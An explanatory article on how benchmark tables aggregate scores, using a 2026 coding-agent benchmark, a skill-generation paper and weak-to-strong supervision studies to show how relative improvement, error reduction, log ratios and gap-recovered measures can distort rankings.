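# How to report and read machine-learning benchmark tables: averages, percentage improvements and small sets of test problems

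## What a benchmark table holds and what its average leaves out

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing machine-learning systems under the same conditions. It consists of data, a scoring rule and often a limit on time or computing power. Researchers usually report the results in a table with a row for each system and a column for each test problem. A last column often condenses each row into one number, such as an average percentage improvement over a reference system. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues note in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that averaging is the most common way to calculate that number.

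The argument over the last column is old. Smith (1988) wrote in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that people saw a single figure for processor speed as a necessary evil at best, but argued that they would use one regardless, so they had better pick a good one.

### One table from 2026

The parts of a benchmark table are easiest to learn from a real example. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI coding agents do the everyday work of a machine-learning researcher. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, write code and run commands. The benchmark's name stands for one graphics card and seven research challenges. For each challenge, the agent receives a modest but working training script and a locked script that loads the data and does the scoring. It has 40 to 120 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 graphics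 card to train a better model. It may not use the internet, and it must train from scratch except in the segmentation task, where two pretrained networks are available.

From here on, this report calls each agent a *method*, meaning one of the things being compared, and each of the seven tasks an *instance*, meaning a test problem on which every method gets a score. An instance contains many *items*, the individual images, molecules or news articles that the trained model has to get right. The *metric* is the rule that turns the answers on those items into a score. For some metrics, a lower score is better.

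| Instance | Data | Metric | Better | Items scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Language modelling | Shakespeare's text, one character at a time | Bits per byte: the bits the model needs, on average, to encode the next character | Lower | about 100,000 |
| 2. Image classification | TinyImageNet, 200 classes | Accuracy: share of images with the right label | Higher | about 10,000 |
| 3. Segmentation | Pascal VOC 2012 photographs | Mean intersection over union (mIoU): overlap of the predicted and true regions as a share of the area they jointly cover, averaged over classes | Higher | 1,449 |
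| 4. Graph learning | Molecules that do or do not inhibit HIV | AUROC: the chance that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one; 0.5 is guessing | Higher | about 4,000 |
| 5. Tabular prediction | Forest cover, 7 types | Accuracy | Higher | about 58,000 |
| 6. Forecasting | Electricity transformer readings | Mean squared error: the average squared gap between forecast and reading | Lower | 4,800 |
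| 7. Text classification | AG News, 4 topics | Accuracy | Higher | 7,600 |

Items and instances are easy to confuse, partly because usage varies. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* listing, which covers seven agents on seven research-competition tasks, counts each whole task as an "item". The difference affects how much evidence a table holds. 1GC-7RC scores its agents on roughly 186,000 items, which is plenty for measuring one trained model's accuracy on AG News, but it provides a sample of only seven for judging whether an agent does well across machine learning in general.

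A *run* is one attempt by one method at one instance. Kampa and colleagues gave every agent five runs at every task, 245 in all, because both the language model and the training involve chance. They report the mean score and the standard deviation, which measures how far the runs scatter around the mean. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) formalizes the reason by distinguishing model *i*'s true performance on task *j*, which nobody observes, from the estimate that the benchmark data give.

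The *baseline* is the reference against which gains count. Here it is the training script that every agent starts from, run as it stands.

| | 1. Bits per byte ↓ | 2. Accuracy ↑ | 3. mIoU ↑ | 4. AUROC ↑ | 5. Accuracy ↑ | 6. Squared error ↓ | 7. Accuracy ↑ | Aggregate ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (one run) | 3.438 | 0.343 | 0.660 | 0.706 | 0.806 | 0.384 | 0.793 | – |
| Published reference | 2.120 | 0.627 | – | 0.848 | 0.969 | 0.375 | 0.905 | – |
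| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2325 ± 0.2097 (3 runs) | 0.6813 ± 0.0252 | 0.8322 ± 0.0074 | 0.7663 ± 0.0116 | 0.9632 ± 0.0063 | 0.3809 ± 0.0049 | 0.9211 ± 0.0024 | +0.293 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 2.1797 ± 0.0123 (4 runs) | 0.6619 ± 0.0592 | 0.8047 ± 0.0217 | 0.7771 ± 0.0156 | 0.9682 ± 0.0031 | 0.3895 ± 0.0068 | 0.9214 ± 0.0076 | +0.281 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 2.0863 ± 0.0234 | 0.6897 ± 0.0179 (4 runs) | 0.8073 ± 0.0340 | 0.7754 ± 0.0117 | 0.9704 ± 0.0013 | 0.3761 ± 0.0035 | 0.9212 ± 0.0062 | +0.302 |
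| Codex CLI, GPT 5.5 | 2.0964 ± 0.0724 | 0.6638 ± 0.0517 | 0.7855 ± 0.0226 | 0.7783 ± 0.0389 | 0.9724 ± 0.0003 | 0.3803 ± 0.0028 | 0.9318 ± 0.0025 | +0.287 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 2.5643 ± 0.2858 | 0.6015 ± 0.0553 | 0.6036 ± 0.1772 | 0.7611 ± 0.0276 | 0.9645 ± 0.0047 | 0.3835 ± 0.0021 | 0.8972 ± 0.0160 | +0.190 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 2.1741 ± 0.0475 | 0.5932 ± 0.0639 | 0.7302 ± 0.0431 | 0.7768 ± 0.0096 | 0.9677 ± 0.0049 | 0.3848 ± 0.0115 | 0.8953 ± 0.0247 | +0.233 |
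| OpenCode, Qwen 3.6+ | 2.2971 ± 0.1354 (4 runs) | 0.5614 ± 0.0988 | 0.6259 ± 0.1735 (4 runs) | 0.7705 ± 0.0133 | 0.9557 ± 0.0090 | 0.3880 ± 0.0044 | 0.8974 ± 0.0157 | +0.188 |

The published references come from earlier papers that used different hardware and training times, and sometimes pretrained weights. Kampa and colleagues warn against direct comparison, and the aggregate does not include the references.

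Six of the 245 runs produced no valid score, so five cells rest on three or four runs. For example, two of Sonnet 4.6's five language-modelling runs saved the trained model in a form that the locked scoring script could not load. The mean leaves out failed runs. Sonnet's 2.2325 therefore describes only the runs that produced a score, and the aggregate has the same limitation. Kampa and colleagues print the success rates in an appendix, but the last column does not reflect them.

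Using the mean instead of the best run also affects the ranking. When Kampa and colleagues aggregate each agent's best run on every task, GPT 5.5 moves from third place to a tie with Opus 4.7 at +0.325. They prefer the mean for their main analysis because they want to measure typical performance, which is sensible for anyone who will run the agent once and use the result.

### How seven scores become one

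No one can average the seven columns as they stand. Bits per byte, accuracy, overlap, ranking quality and squared error have different units, and two of the seven columns run in the opposite direction from the rest. Kampa and colleagues get round this by turning every score into a relative improvement, the gain divided by the baseline's score. With *s* for an agent's mean score on a task and *b* for the baseline's score, the aggregate over the seven tasks is

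$$\text{Agg} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{t=1}^{7} g_t, \qquad g_t = \begin{cases} (s_t - b_t)/b_t & \text{if higher is better} \\ (b_t - s_t)/b_t & \text{if lower is better} \end{cases}$$

For Sonnet 4.6 the terms come out as follows.

| Instance | Calculation | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language modelling | (3.438 − 2.2325) / 3.438 | 0.351 |
| 2. Image classification | (0.6813 − 0.343) / 0.343 | 0.986 |
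| 3. Segmentation | (0.8322 − 0.660) / 0.660 | 0.261 |
| 4. Graph learning | (0.7663 − 0.706) / 0.706 | 0.085 |
| 5. Tabular prediction | (0.9632 − 0.806) / 0.806 | 0.195 |
| 6. Forecasting | (0.384 − 0.3809) / 0.384 | 0.008 |
| 7. Text classification | (0.9211 − 0.793) / 0.793 | 0.162 |
| Sum | | 2.048 |
| Mean | 2.048 / 7 | 0.293 |

That is the published figure, and the same arithmetic returns the published aggregate for each of the other six agents.

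The terms are very unequal, with image classification supplying 48% of Sonnet's total and forecasting 0.4%. Dividing by the baseline removes the units, but a one-percent gain in squared error still doesn't mean the same as a one-percent gain in accuracy. We also can't infer much about how hard a gain was to get from the size of its term. Sonnet nearly doubled the accuracy of an image classifier whose script trains for only five passes over the data, whereas the forecasting script, a simple linear model, already comes within 2.5% of the published reference.

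Every term also has the baseline score in its denominator, and Kampa and colleagues ran the baseline only once. If the image-classification script had scored 0.353 instead of 0.343, Sonnet's term would have fallen from 0.986 to 0.930 and its aggregate from +0.293 to +0.285. The other agents would have lost about as much, so the change would mostly affect the size of the headline figure and hardly alter the ranking. The forecasting result is more sensitive to the baseline because Sonnet's whole gain there is 0.003. The agents' own forecasting scores have standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.012 between runs. Repeated runs of the unchanged baseline script would probably vary less, but a single run can't show whether they do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that grew out of the work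 of ten governments' evaluators, advises that baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". The guide is more about testing models than agents, but the same reasoning applies to both.

Kampa and colleagues deserve credit for printing every task score, every baseline and the formula, because readers could not make all these checks without them. Many tables leave this information out. Heiser's *Systems Benchmarking Crimes* lists "missing sub-benchmark results" and "relative numbers only" among common offences in computer-systems research, and either one would have made the calculation above impossible to redo.

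### What the number might be for

Sonnet's average of +0.293 is correct, but its usefulness depends on what the reader wants to know. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to settle that before running any evaluations.

Most readers probably want to know which agent to use on a problem that is not among the seven. For them the tasks are a sample, and the average is a guess at how well an agent will do on other problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction within a single benchmark. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on exactly the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always the more uncertain, and NIST found that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but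 not in generalized accuracy. Generalizing from seven tasks is much less certain than generalizing from hundreds of questions.

Each "agent" in the 1GC-7RC table is a model together with the program around it, which researchers call a scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank these pairs and the models alone. Its scale runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in scores due to lasting differences between the things ranked. Rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs reached 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models reached only 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the model figures by at most about 0.10, because the missing information was how each model behaves in other scaffolds. 1GC-7RC tried every model in only one scaffold, so its table is much stronger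 evidence about Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 than about Sonnet 4.6 itself. The high figures for pairs don't transfer to 1GC-7RC either, since nearly all of the data behind them came from nine benchmarks with 33 to 307 tasks each.

A laboratory that runs the same jobs every night needs to know which method finishes them all soonest, and it doesn't need to generalize to other jobs. Smith treats this as the basic question about computers and gives an example. Computer 1 needs 1 second for one program and 1,000 seconds for another, while Computer 3 needs 20 seconds for each. Computer 1 is twenty times faster on the first program, but running both takes 1,001 seconds on Computer 1 and 40 on Computer 3. The laboratory can choose between them by comparing total times, without percentages. Mashey (2004), in *War of the Benchmark Means*, separates this kind of analysis, which needs a list of the programs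 that matter and how often they run, from analysis that treats a suite of programs as a sample. For sampling, Mashey's conditions include using representative programs and avoiding small samples.

The 1GC-7RC aggregate doesn't include time, so the laboratory can't use it to answer its question. Kampa and colleagues do report that GPT 5.5 in Codex CLI used about three and a half of the seven hours allowed across all tasks, while the other agents typically used all their time. A laboratory short of computing time might well prefer that agent, even though it placed third.

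Another reader may care only about how often one method beats another. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They separate benchmarks that combine scores from benchmarks that combine each task's ranking. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), which also had to combine overlap scores and squared errors, averaged ranks. The choice can reverse a comparison. Sonnet 4.6 has a higher aggregate than GPT 5.5, +0.293 against +0.287, but GPT 5.5 has the better mean score on five of the seven tasks. Sonnet's lead comes entirely from image classification and segmentation, where its margins are wide.

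Three things make it hard to answer any of these questions from the scores. First, the same gain can be expressed as several different percentages. Sonnet's gain in image classification is 34 percentage points, a 99% relative improvement or a 51% error reduction, and it would be a different number again as a share of the gap to a strong reference. Second, one large gain can outweigh several small ones in an arithmetic mean, though a geometric mean would reduce its effect, and a positive total can hide a loss. Kimi K2.5, for example, ends at +0.190 despite segmenting images worse than the script it started from. Third, rankings based on a small set of test problems can depend on which problems are included. When Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked over 55 language models on every possible choice of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, six different models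 ranked first.

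## Measuring the gain on a single instance

On a test of 100 questions with four possible answers each, a baseline gets 40 right and a new method gets 50. A paper can truthfully report this gain of ten questions as 10 points, 25%, 17% or 40%, depending on what the writer divides the ten by.

Some of the measures need reference scores besides the baseline. Guessing would get about 25 questions right. Suppose a strong reference model gets 65. In the formulas, *b* is the baseline's score, *s* the new method's, *g* the score from guessing and *r* the strong reference model's, all as fractions of 1.

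| Measure | Formula | From 40% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | *s* − *b* | 10 points |
| Relative improvement | (*s* − *b*) / *b* | 25% |
| Error reduction | (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) | 16.7% |
| Ratio | *s* / *b* | 1.25 |
| Log ratio | ln(*s* / *b*) | 0.223 |
| Gap recovered | (*s* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*) | 40% |
| Scaled score | (*s* − *g*) / (*r* − *g*) | 0.375 for the baseline, 0.625 for the method |

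Relative improvement divides the gain by the distance from zero to the baseline, which is 40 questions here. Error reduction divides it by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score (60 questions), and gap recovered divides it by the distance from the baseline to the strong reference (25 questions). Error reduction therefore equals gap recovered when the reference score is perfect. Most problems with these measures arise because one of the distances is very short or starts from a meaningless point.

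### What each measure is good for

Percentage points are the easiest measure to translate into practical terms. A gain of ten points means ten more right answers in every hundred, so anyone who knows the value of a right answer can work out the value of the gain. But a rise from 50% to 51% and a rise from 98% to 99% both count as one point, although the second removes half of the remaining errors.

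Gains measured in points also tend to favour whatever starts low. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tests whether a model that trains on its own checked answers improves most at its weakest kind of problem. A kind of problem that starts lower gains more points for the same effort, so comparing points would have favoured the weak kind. The paper instead divides each gain by one minus the starting success rate and calls the result the headroom closed, which is another name for error reduction. It also adds a control, a second kind of problem that starts low, in case low starters close more headroom too.

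Relative improvement works best for quantities that have a true zero and no upper limit, such as running time, cost or words per second. If one program needs 100 seconds and another needs 80, the second takes 20% less time and runs 25% faster. Both statements are correct, so the writer has to say whether the percentage refers to time or to speed. A ratio such as "a speedup of 1.25×" (old time divided by new time) is safer because it leaves little room for confusion, whereas "200% faster" could mean twice or three times the speed.

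Gap recovered and scaled scores are useful when both references mean something to the reader. Researchers who study game-playing agents have long scaled scores so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1, which lets readers compare games with very different point systems. However, every figure then depends on the references. If the strong model in the small example had scored 55% instead of 65%, the same ten-question gain would have been 67% of the gap instead of 40%.

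### Gains and losses of unequal size

A rise from 40% to 50% is a relative improvement of 25%, but a fall from 50% back to 40% is a loss of only 20%. The mismatch grows with the size of the change. Doubling a score is a gain of 100%, but halving it again is a loss of only 50%. A positive score can't lose more than 100%, while a gain has no such limit.

Statisticians who look for errors in price data have the same problem. If a shop halves a price and later restores it, the recorded changes are −50% and then +100%. *Covariate-dependent control limits for the detection of abnormal price changes* (2019) describes a remedy that Hidiroglou and Berthelot proposed in 1986. Their method takes the ratio of new price to old. For a rise, it subtracts one from the ratio. For a fall, it inverts the ratio, subtracts one and makes the result negative. Doubling then counts as +1 and halving as −1. The full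 version first compares each ratio with the median ratio, which is taken to be 1 here. For small changes, the result is almost the same as the logarithm of the ratio.

The log ratio treats gains and losses symmetrically with a single formula. Doubling a score gives ln 2 = 0.693 and halving it gives −0.693. *Accounting statement analysis at industry level* (2023), which recommends log ratios for company accounts, points out that swapping the top and bottom of the fraction changes only the sign.

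Log ratios also add up across successive improvements. If one improvement raises a score from 40% to 50% and another raises it from 50% to 60%, the relative improvements are 25% and 20%, but the relative improvement from 40% to 60% is 50%, not their sum of 45%. The log ratios are 0.223 and 0.182, and their sum, 0.405, is the log ratio of the whole step. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) credits Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1985), among others, with showing that relative change lacks both properties, and traces the log ratio back to an 1879 paper by McAlister.

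Few readers think in logarithms, so it makes sense to calculate with log ratios and then convert back for the table. For example, a log ratio of 0.223 becomes a ratio of 1.25, because *e* to the power 0.223 is 1.25. For small gains the conversion hardly matters, since a 5% improvement has a log ratio of 0.049. Log ratios only work for scores above zero, and they don't suit every metric.

Percentage improvements don't suit bits per byte, the language-modelling metric in the 1GC-7RC table, because it is already a logarithm. Sonnet 4.6 cut it from the baseline's 3.438 to 2.2325, a difference of 1.2 bits. Each bit saved doubles the probability that the model gives to the correct next character, so Sonnet's model gives that character about 2.3 times the baseline's probability, in the geometric average. The benchmark's formula turns the same result into a 35% improvement, which is hard to interpret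 because it is a percentage of a logarithm. It also measures progress towards zero bits, which is out of reach because Shakespeare's text isn't perfectly predictable.

The problem is milder with squared error. Opus 4.7 reduced the squared forecasting error by 2.1%. Many forecasting papers report the square root of this error instead, and by that measure the same forecasts are only 1.0% better.

### Low baselines

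Relative improvement is most misleading when the baseline is close to zero. *Prompt2Skill* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a short task description into a "skill", a text file of instructions that a language model reads before it starts work. The paper tests the skills with five models on four benchmarks, which cover trivia questions, reading comprehension, competition mathematics and spreadsheet editing. The comparison methods included direct prompting, with no skill, and skills that other people had published.

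The abstract gives an average improvement of 10.8% over direct prompting, and the conclusion gives 36.1% over the same baseline. Both figures can be calculated from the scores in the main table. The mean gain is 10.8 percentage points, as the introduction makes clearer, and the mean of the relative improvements is 36.1%.

The average gain over the off-the-shelf skills is 12.0 points, only 1.2 more than the gain over direct prompting. The conclusion, however, reports an average relative improvement of 83.0% over those skills, which makes them look much worse than no skill at all. Most of that figure comes from one result. On the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, the smallest model (Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters) scored 0.048 with the off-the-shelf skill and 0.492 with the new one, an improvement of 925%. This contributes 48.7 of the 83.0 percentage points in an average over 19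 pairs of model and benchmark. The other 18 pairs average 36.2%.

Ni and colleagues caution in an appendix that the two averages are not gains in percentage points and that "a pair with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change". This warning would have been more useful next to the figures in the conclusion.

A low baseline can even change the direction of a result. In the main table, the off-the-shelf skills give another model, Qwen3-8B, an average relative improvement of 14.7%:

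| Benchmark | Direct prompting | Off-the-shelf skill | Points | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.431 | 0.496 | +6.5 | +15% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.738 | 0.657 | −8.1 | −11% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.208 | 0.128 | −8.0 | −38% |
| Spreadsheets | 0.044 | 0.085 | +4.1 | +93% |
| Mean | | | −1.4 | +14.7% |

The skills made the model worse by 1.4 points on average. The relative figure is positive because direct prompting solved only about 12 of the 280 spreadsheet tasks, so solving another dozen nearly doubled the score on those tasks.

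Relative improvement is undefined when the baseline is zero. The small Llama model could not complete any spreadsheet task, so Ni and colleagues left that pair out and averaged over the other 19. Leaving it out was reasonable, but it means that a baseline of zero has no effect on the average, while one just above zero can largely determine it.

### Accuracy or error

A model that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy has improved its accuracy by about 1% and halved its errors. Authors can choose either description, and the choice matters most when baselines vary a lot between instances, as they do in 1GC-7RC.

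The table below shows Sonnet 4.6's results on the five tasks with accuracy-like metrics, where 1 is a perfect score. One column gives the largest relative improvement possible over the baseline.

| Instance | Baseline | Sonnet 4.6 | Relative improvement | Largest possible | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.343 | 0.6813 | 98.6% | 191.5% | 51.5% |
| Segmentation | 0.660 | 0.8322 | 26.1% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
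| Graph learning | 0.706 | 0.7663 | 8.5% | 41.6% | 20.5% |
| Tabular prediction | 0.806 | 0.9632 | 19.5% | 24.1% | 81.0% |
| Text classification | 0.793 | 0.9211 | 16.2% | 26.1% | 61.9% |

An agent with perfect scores on graph learning, tabular prediction and text classification would gain 92 percentage points of relative improvement from the three tasks combined. Sonnet gained 99 from image classification alone, though its model still gets almost a third of the images wrong. Because the baseline on that task is only 34%, the task supplies nearly half of Sonnet's total.

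Error reduction divides the relative improvement by the largest relative improvement possible, so it removes this imbalance. Kampa and colleagues report enough data to recompute the whole aggregate using error reduction on these five tasks. The calculation for language modelling and forecasting stays the same, because lower scores are better there and the original formula already divides by the baseline's error.

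| Agent | Published aggregate | Aggregate with error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 30.2% | 44.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.7% | 43.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.3% | 36.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 18.8% | 29.3% |

Switching from relative improvement to error reduction moves GPT 5.5 ahead of Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6+ ahead of Kimi K2.5, although the agents' work is the same. The top two agents change because error reduction gives more weight to tasks with high baselines. On tabular prediction, GPT 5.5 leads Sonnet by 0.9 accuracy points, or 1.1% as relative improvement and 4.7% as error reduction. Its lead on text classification grows from 1.3% to 5.2%. Sonnet's lead on image classification shrinks from 5.1% to 2.7%. Its lead on segmentation nearly doubles, but not by enough to offset the other changes.

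The new order isn't more correct than the old one. The gap between GPT 5.5 and Sonnet is 0.6 points in one column and 0.2 in the other, and both are small next to the variation between runs, so the table doesn't reliably show which model is second. It gives stronger support for placing Opus 4.7 first and Kimi K2.6 fifth, because they hold those positions under both measures.

Error reduction has the opposite weakness of exaggerating small differences near the top of the scale. A method that moves from 99.0% to 99.5% has removed half the errors, but on a test of 1,000 items that is five items. Some of the remaining "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, in which case a good model shouldn't get a perfect score.

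The size of a log ratio also depends on whether we use accuracy or the error rate. In the small example, accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, a log ratio of 0.223, while the error rate falls from 60% to 50%, a log ratio of −0.182. Using odds, right answers divided by wrong ones, removes this disagreement. The odds rise from 40:60 to 50:50, a factor of 1.5, and the odds of a wrong answer fall by the same factor, so the log ratios are 0.405 and −0.405. This is probably the most even-handed way to state a gain in accuracy, although it's less familiar to most readers and becomes infinite at a perfect score.

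### Scores that don't start at zero

Dividing by the baseline's score assumes that a score of zero means no ability, which isn't true of many metrics. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, the metric used for graph learning, so the baseline's 0.706 is 0.206 above chance. Sonnet's improvement to 0.7663 is a gain of 8.5% measured from zero and 29.3% measured from chance.

Changing the zero on this task alone raises Sonnet's published aggregate from 0.293 to about 0.322. GPT 5.5, which did slightly better on graph learning, rises from 0.287 to just over 0.322. So a defensible correction to one column is enough to eliminate Sonnet's lead, even without switching to error reduction.

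Accuracy has a chance level too, which varies by task. Random guessing gets about 25% right on AG News, which has four topics, and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. If we measure accuracy from chance instead of from zero, Sonnet's gain on AG News is 24% instead of 16%, and its gain on TinyImageNet barely changes.

Error reduction avoids this difficulty. Correcting for chance multiplies the old and new scores' distances from a perfect score by the same factor, so the ratio of those distances doesn't change. Sonnet removes 20.5% of the baseline's shortfall in AUROC whether the scale starts at 0 or at 0.5. This is a good reason to prefer error reduction for metrics with a substantial chance level and a meaningful perfect score.

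For some tests, researchers can't calculate the chance level and have to measure it. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) does this for ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program, so that researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The usual figure is the gap between the two scores. The paper adds the score of an agent that acts at random. One trained agent got 5.1 times this chance score on new levels when it sampled actions from its own probabilities, but scored below chance when it always took its most probable action. The gap alone would not reveal either fact. In one game, heist, the trained agents' scores on new levels were indistinguishable from random play, so a percentage improvement there would describe noise. The paper recommends reporting the random score for both sets of levels.

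### Recovering more than the whole gap

Gap recovered is a standard measure in one area of AI safety research. Weak-to-strong experiments imitate a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model plays the part of the people. It labels the training data and makes mistakes, and researchers then train a larger model on those labels. They compare the result with two references: the small model itself, and the larger model after training on correct answers, which they call the ceiling. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure for this purpose in 2023:

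$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A value of 0 means that the larger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. These are sensible reference points that accuracy alone doesn't provide, but the denominator causes a problem.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained a large DeepSeek model on answers from a smaller one. They first kept only the answers that the smaller model gave consistently, then added harder questions that the larger model had answered itself. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the smaller model got 11.4% right, the ceiling was 19.6% and their method reached 21.8%. The method gained 10.4 points over the smaller model, and the gap between the smaller model and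 the ceiling is 8.2 points, so the paper reports that the method recovered 126.83% of the gap.

The three scores are 57, 98 and 109 correct answers out of 500. The method beat the ceiling by eleven questions, which is a good result, but "126.83%" is a strange way to describe it because a method can't recover more than all of something. The ceiling is an ordinary reference score that a method can exceed. One extra right answer moves the percentage by 2.4 points, so the two decimal places are meaningless. The result is also the best of 20 combinations of filter settings in that table, all scored on the same 500 questions.

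Shi and colleagues checked the result on a larger test of 5,000 problems. The weak model scored 9.34%, the ceiling was 20.12% and the method scored 20.9%, so it closed 107.24% of the gap. Compared with the small test, the method's accuracy fell by 0.9 points and its share of the gap by almost 20 points. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower shares to the weak model's poorer score on the larger test, but this explains very little of the drop in this case. With the weak model's old score of 11.4% and the other two new scores, the share would have been 108.9%. The share fell mainly because the method's lead over the ceiling shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8. Another of their settings went from exactly 100% of the gap on the small test to 76% on the large one.

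Comparisons between models suffer as well. The same paper reports results on grade-school mathematics problems for two families of models:

| Models | Weak | Ceiling | Simple training on weak labels | Shi and colleagues' method | Gain in points | Gain in gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 74.80% | 80.36% | 75.20% | 81.50% | 6.3 | from 7% to 121% |
| DeepSeek | 48.36% | 75.66% | 62.39% | 72.94% | 10.6 | from 51% to 90% |

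The method added more correct answers for the DeepSeek model than for the Llama model, but the Llama result is about three times as large in the last column because the weak Llama model starts only 5.6 points below its ceiling, compared with 27.3 for DeepSeek. The two columns measure different things, and the method did pass its reference with Llama but not with DeepSeek. Still, a reader who saw only the percentages would be misled about where the method added the most correct answers.

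### The same measure in 2026

Alignment researchers still report the gap recovered. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents spent five days looking for better weak-to-strong training methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers, and the best of those recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97.

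That comparison comes from one dataset, in which the model has to predict which chat replies people prefer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that they used only this dataset for the search and kept two others, mathematics and coding, for a later test. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made the model worse in coding. The evidence therefore covers three tasks and one pair of models, and the headline figure is for the task the agents had been optimizing.

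Wen and colleagues chose that pair partly because the gap between the weak model and the strong one was substantial. This was sensible, because a large denominator keeps the measure stable, but readers can learn little from the results about pairs with a small gap. Anthropic's announcement gives the share of the gap but not the accuracies behind it, so readers can't work out how many more correct answers the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 represents. The jump would be about 15 points of accuracy if the gap were 20 points, and less than 4 if it were 5.

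When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues reported this as a plain difference.

### Denominators near zero

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, use an almost identical formula. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which a model has put together the information it needs to recognize an author. They gave the model a passage by the wrong author but replaced the model's activity at one layer with its activity on a passage by the right author. They then measured how far this moved the similarity score from the wrong author's towards the right author's, as a percentage of the distance between the two.

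Some of their models give the two passages very similar scores. If the wrong author gets 0.80 and the right one 0.81, a replacement that produces 0.84 has "recovered" 400% of the gap. Kulumba and colleagues therefore prefer a measure they call rank recovery, the share of cases in which the right author's passage scores higher than the wrong author's after the replacement. It lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is chance.

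They say that they use rank recovery for all the figures in the main text and leave percentage recovery to the appendix, but one main figure, on how the models develop during training, still shows percentages. Ranks were too coarse to pick up gradual changes early in training. In the caption, they attribute the extreme values to the known instability of percentage recovery. Ranks avoid such extreme values, but they don't show whether a win was narrow or wide.

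The 1GC-7RC forecasting task shows how a small gap magnifies differences between agents. The baseline's squared error is 0.384, which is 0.009 above the published reference, used here only to illustrate the arithmetic. No agent improved or worsened the error by more than about 2%, but in terms of gap recovered, Opus 4.7 closes 88% of the gap and Opus 4.6 falls behind the baseline by 61% of it. The standard deviation between Opus 4.6's own runs is 0.0068, or 76% of the gap. If gap recovered were averaged over the tasks, the forecasting column would be mostly noise and could easily decide the ranking.

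A common fix is to set a minimum for the denominator. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, does this when measuring how much a trading strategy's results shrink on new data. The measure divides the strength of the evidence for the strategy in the data used to choose it by the strength of the evidence in later data. The ratio is undefined when the later evidence is zero, so the paper sets a minimum of 0.5 for the denominator. This prevents the worst values but makes the result depend on the minimum. If the two strengths are 3 and 0.2, a minimum of 0.5 gives a ratio of 6 and a minimum of 0.3 gives 10.

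Nikolopoulos concludes that the ratio is suitable only for ranking strategies within one study and recommends the plain difference, here 2.8, for comparisons between studies. The difference can be computed for every pair of values and needs no floor. Differences in accuracy, bits and squared error still have different units, but on a single instance with a short gap the difference is the figure to trust. Shi and colleagues' result exceeds the ceiling by 2.2 points on 500 questions and by 0.8 points on 5,000.

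## Averaging the gains: arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

A method that doubles the speed of one program and leaves another unchanged has speedups of 2× and 1×. Its average speedup is 1.5×, 1.41× or 1.33×, depending on the mean. For *n* positive ratios *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the arithmetic mean (AM), geometric mean (GM) and harmonic mean (HM) are

$$\text{AM} = \frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n}, \qquad \text{GM} = \sqrt[n]{x_1 x_2\cdots x_n}, \qquad \text{HM} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{x_n}}$$

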